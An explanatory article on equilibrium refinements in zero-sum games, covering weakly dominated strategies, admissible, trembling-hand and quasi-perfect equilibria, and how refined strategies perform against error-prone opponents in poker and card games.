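Pebble scores the same as rock except against a fumble, where rock wins and pebble only ties. Pebble is therefore weakly dominated, meaning that rock is never worse and sometimes better. But the row player can still use pebble in equilibrium. Playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each guarantees an average score of 0, and so does the same mix with pebble in place of rock. Against a fumble, the first mix averages 1 and the second averages 2/3.

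Software that computes equilibria can return strategies like the second one. Miltersen and Sørensen give an extreme example, a game called Guess-the-Ace. The first player can end the game at once or offer the second player $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. In equilibrium, the first player makes no offer, so the second player's guess doesn't affect the result. A standard program returned an equilibrium in which the second player guesses that the card is the ace of spades. If the first player makes the offer by mistake, this guess earns about $19 on average, while the opposite guess earns about $981.

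Similar mistakes can occur in hands that come up in normal play. In a three-card poker game with one raise allowed, the same software checked with an ace, the best card, and then only called when the opponent bet. Raising could never have done worse than calling, but a sensible opponent would always fold to a raise, so raising didn't improve the worst case. Against an opponent who sometimes calls raises, the equilibrium player wins less than it could by raising.

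### Refinements of equilibrium

Game theorists have proposed stricter definitions, called refinements, to exclude such strategies. An *admissible* equilibrium uses no weakly dominated strategies. Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý, in *Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, describe a way to find one:

1. Compute the value of the game.
2. Among the strategies that guarantee this value, choose the one that earns most against an opponent who uses every action with some probability.

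If the opponent in the pebble game chooses each column a quarter of the time, the mix with rock earns 0.25 and the mix with pebble earns 0.17, so this method selects the mix with rock.

Admissibility doesn't exclude every foolish strategy. Suppose the first player in Guess-the-Ace can also give the second player another $1,000 after a wrong guess. Guessing the ace is no longer dominated, because the first player might give the money only if the second player guessed the ace. *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria* (Farina, 2024) uses this example to show why a player also needs to respond sensibly after an opponent's mistake.

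A *trembling-hand* equilibrium assumes that players occasionally make mistakes. In its basic form, each player must choose every available action with at least some small probability ε. The trembling-hand equilibrium is a limit of equilibria under this rule as ε shrinks to zero. Under the same rule, the first player in Guess-the-Ace sometimes makes the offer, so the second player has to choose the better guess, however small ε is.

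Players in this version must also allow for their own future mistakes, so they may avoid a good action for fear of misplaying later. Blume and Meier (2019) note in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that the resulting equilibria can be inadmissible in games with several moves. A *quasi-perfect* equilibrium avoids this problem because each player prepares for the other's mistakes but not their own.

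*Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) introduces the *one-sided quasi-perfect* equilibrium, which assumes that only the opponent makes mistakes. This assumption suits a computer playing against people. The equilibrium is also easier to compute, because ε affects only how the program scores strategies, not which ones are feasible.

*Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* (2018) gives an algorithm for computing equilibria that account for players' occasional mistakes. The algorithm solves the game for a small ε, which controls how often players make mistakes, and checks whether the form of the solution would stay optimal for every smaller ε. If not, it reduces ε and tries again.

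In a version of Leduc with 13 ranks of cards, the one-sided equilibrium took 8 seconds to compute for the first player, compared with 43 for an ordinary quasi-perfect equilibrium and 96 for the basic trembling-hand version. The largest test was a simplified endgame from the Libratus match with about 21.6 million possible endings. The one-sided method took about 20 minutes for one player and 10 for the other, while the basic trembling-hand method failed for both. Even so, refined strategies took roughly 10 to 100 times as long to compute as ordinary equilibrium strategies.

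### Results against opponents who make mistakes

Čermák and colleagues tested how much refinements help by calculating the best and worst that any equilibrium strategy could do against each imperfect opponent. Some opponents were game-playing algorithms stopped before they had converged, and others followed a model of human error in which larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones. The gap between the best and worst equilibrium strategies was large. The refined strategies usually came close to the best and differed little from one another, and even the simplest refinement, admissible equilibrium, did nearly as well as the more complicated ones.

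Farina and Sandholm compared their one-sided strategies with ordinary equilibrium strategies from two commercial solvers. They tested both against strategies that counterfactual regret minimization had produced while converging to equilibrium. The one-sided strategies usually earned more. Their advantage was around 1% of the game's value or less in Goofspiel, a bidding card game, but up to several times the value in the poker endgame. In Liar's Dice, a solver sometimes happened to find a better strategy. Farina and Sandholm describe the experiment as a "first smoke test" and don't claim that it proves an advantage against people.

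These gains were much smaller than what a best response could have earned. In the 13-rank Leduc game, the refined strategy's advantage was at most about the game's value, while the most flawed opponents were exploitable for about ten times that value.

### What a better equilibrium can't gain

The best equilibrium strategy can depend on which mistake the opponent is making. Ganzfried studies what is essentially Ponssard's card game, with bets of 1 and 2. In equilibrium, the second player can call the unused bet of 1 with any probability α between 1/2 and 2/3, and none of the refinements above narrows this range.

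If the second player calls with probability α, the first player loses 2/3 − α by betting 1 with a winning hand and 2α − 1 by betting 1 with a losing hand, compared with the best action. The second player gains the same amount. By calling half the time, the second player gains 1/6 from the mistake with a winning hand and nothing from the mistake with a losing hand. If the second player calls two-thirds of the time, these gains are 0 and 1/3. Ganzfried's *observable perfect equilibrium* assumes that the opponent has made the mistake just observed but is otherwise as rational as possible. In this equilibrium α = 5/9, and the second player gains 1/9 from either mistake.

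A second player who knew which mistake the first player was making could gain far more. If the first player bet 1 only with winning hands, always folding would gain 2/3. If the first player bet 1 only with losing hands, always calling would gain 1. Neither response is part of an equilibrium. Ganzfried recommends using any available evidence about the opponent, and treats the refinement as a way to choose a strategy without such evidence.

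Refinements can't help if the column player has an equilibrium strategy that uses every action. Any equilibrium strategy of the row player earns at least v, the value of the game, against each column, and exactly v against this mixture of all the columns. If it earned more than v against any column, its average against the mixture would also be above v. So every equilibrium strategy of the row player earns exactly v against every opponent. This is why the running game, ordinary rock paper scissors and O'Neill's card game have no gifts.

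In the pebble game, suppose the column player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 20%, and scissors 20%, and fumbles the other 10%. The equilibrium strategy with pebble earns 0.07 a round, the one with rock earns 0.1, and always playing paper earns 0.4. Switching from the pebble strategy to the rock strategy therefore closes only a tenth of the gap to always playing paper. The rock strategy gains more from the fumbles but nothing from the column player's preference for rock.

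Poker players make both kinds of mistake. Even choosing the ideal equilibrium strategy for each opponent earns much less than a best response, only about 30% as much in Ganzfried's Kuhn poker test.
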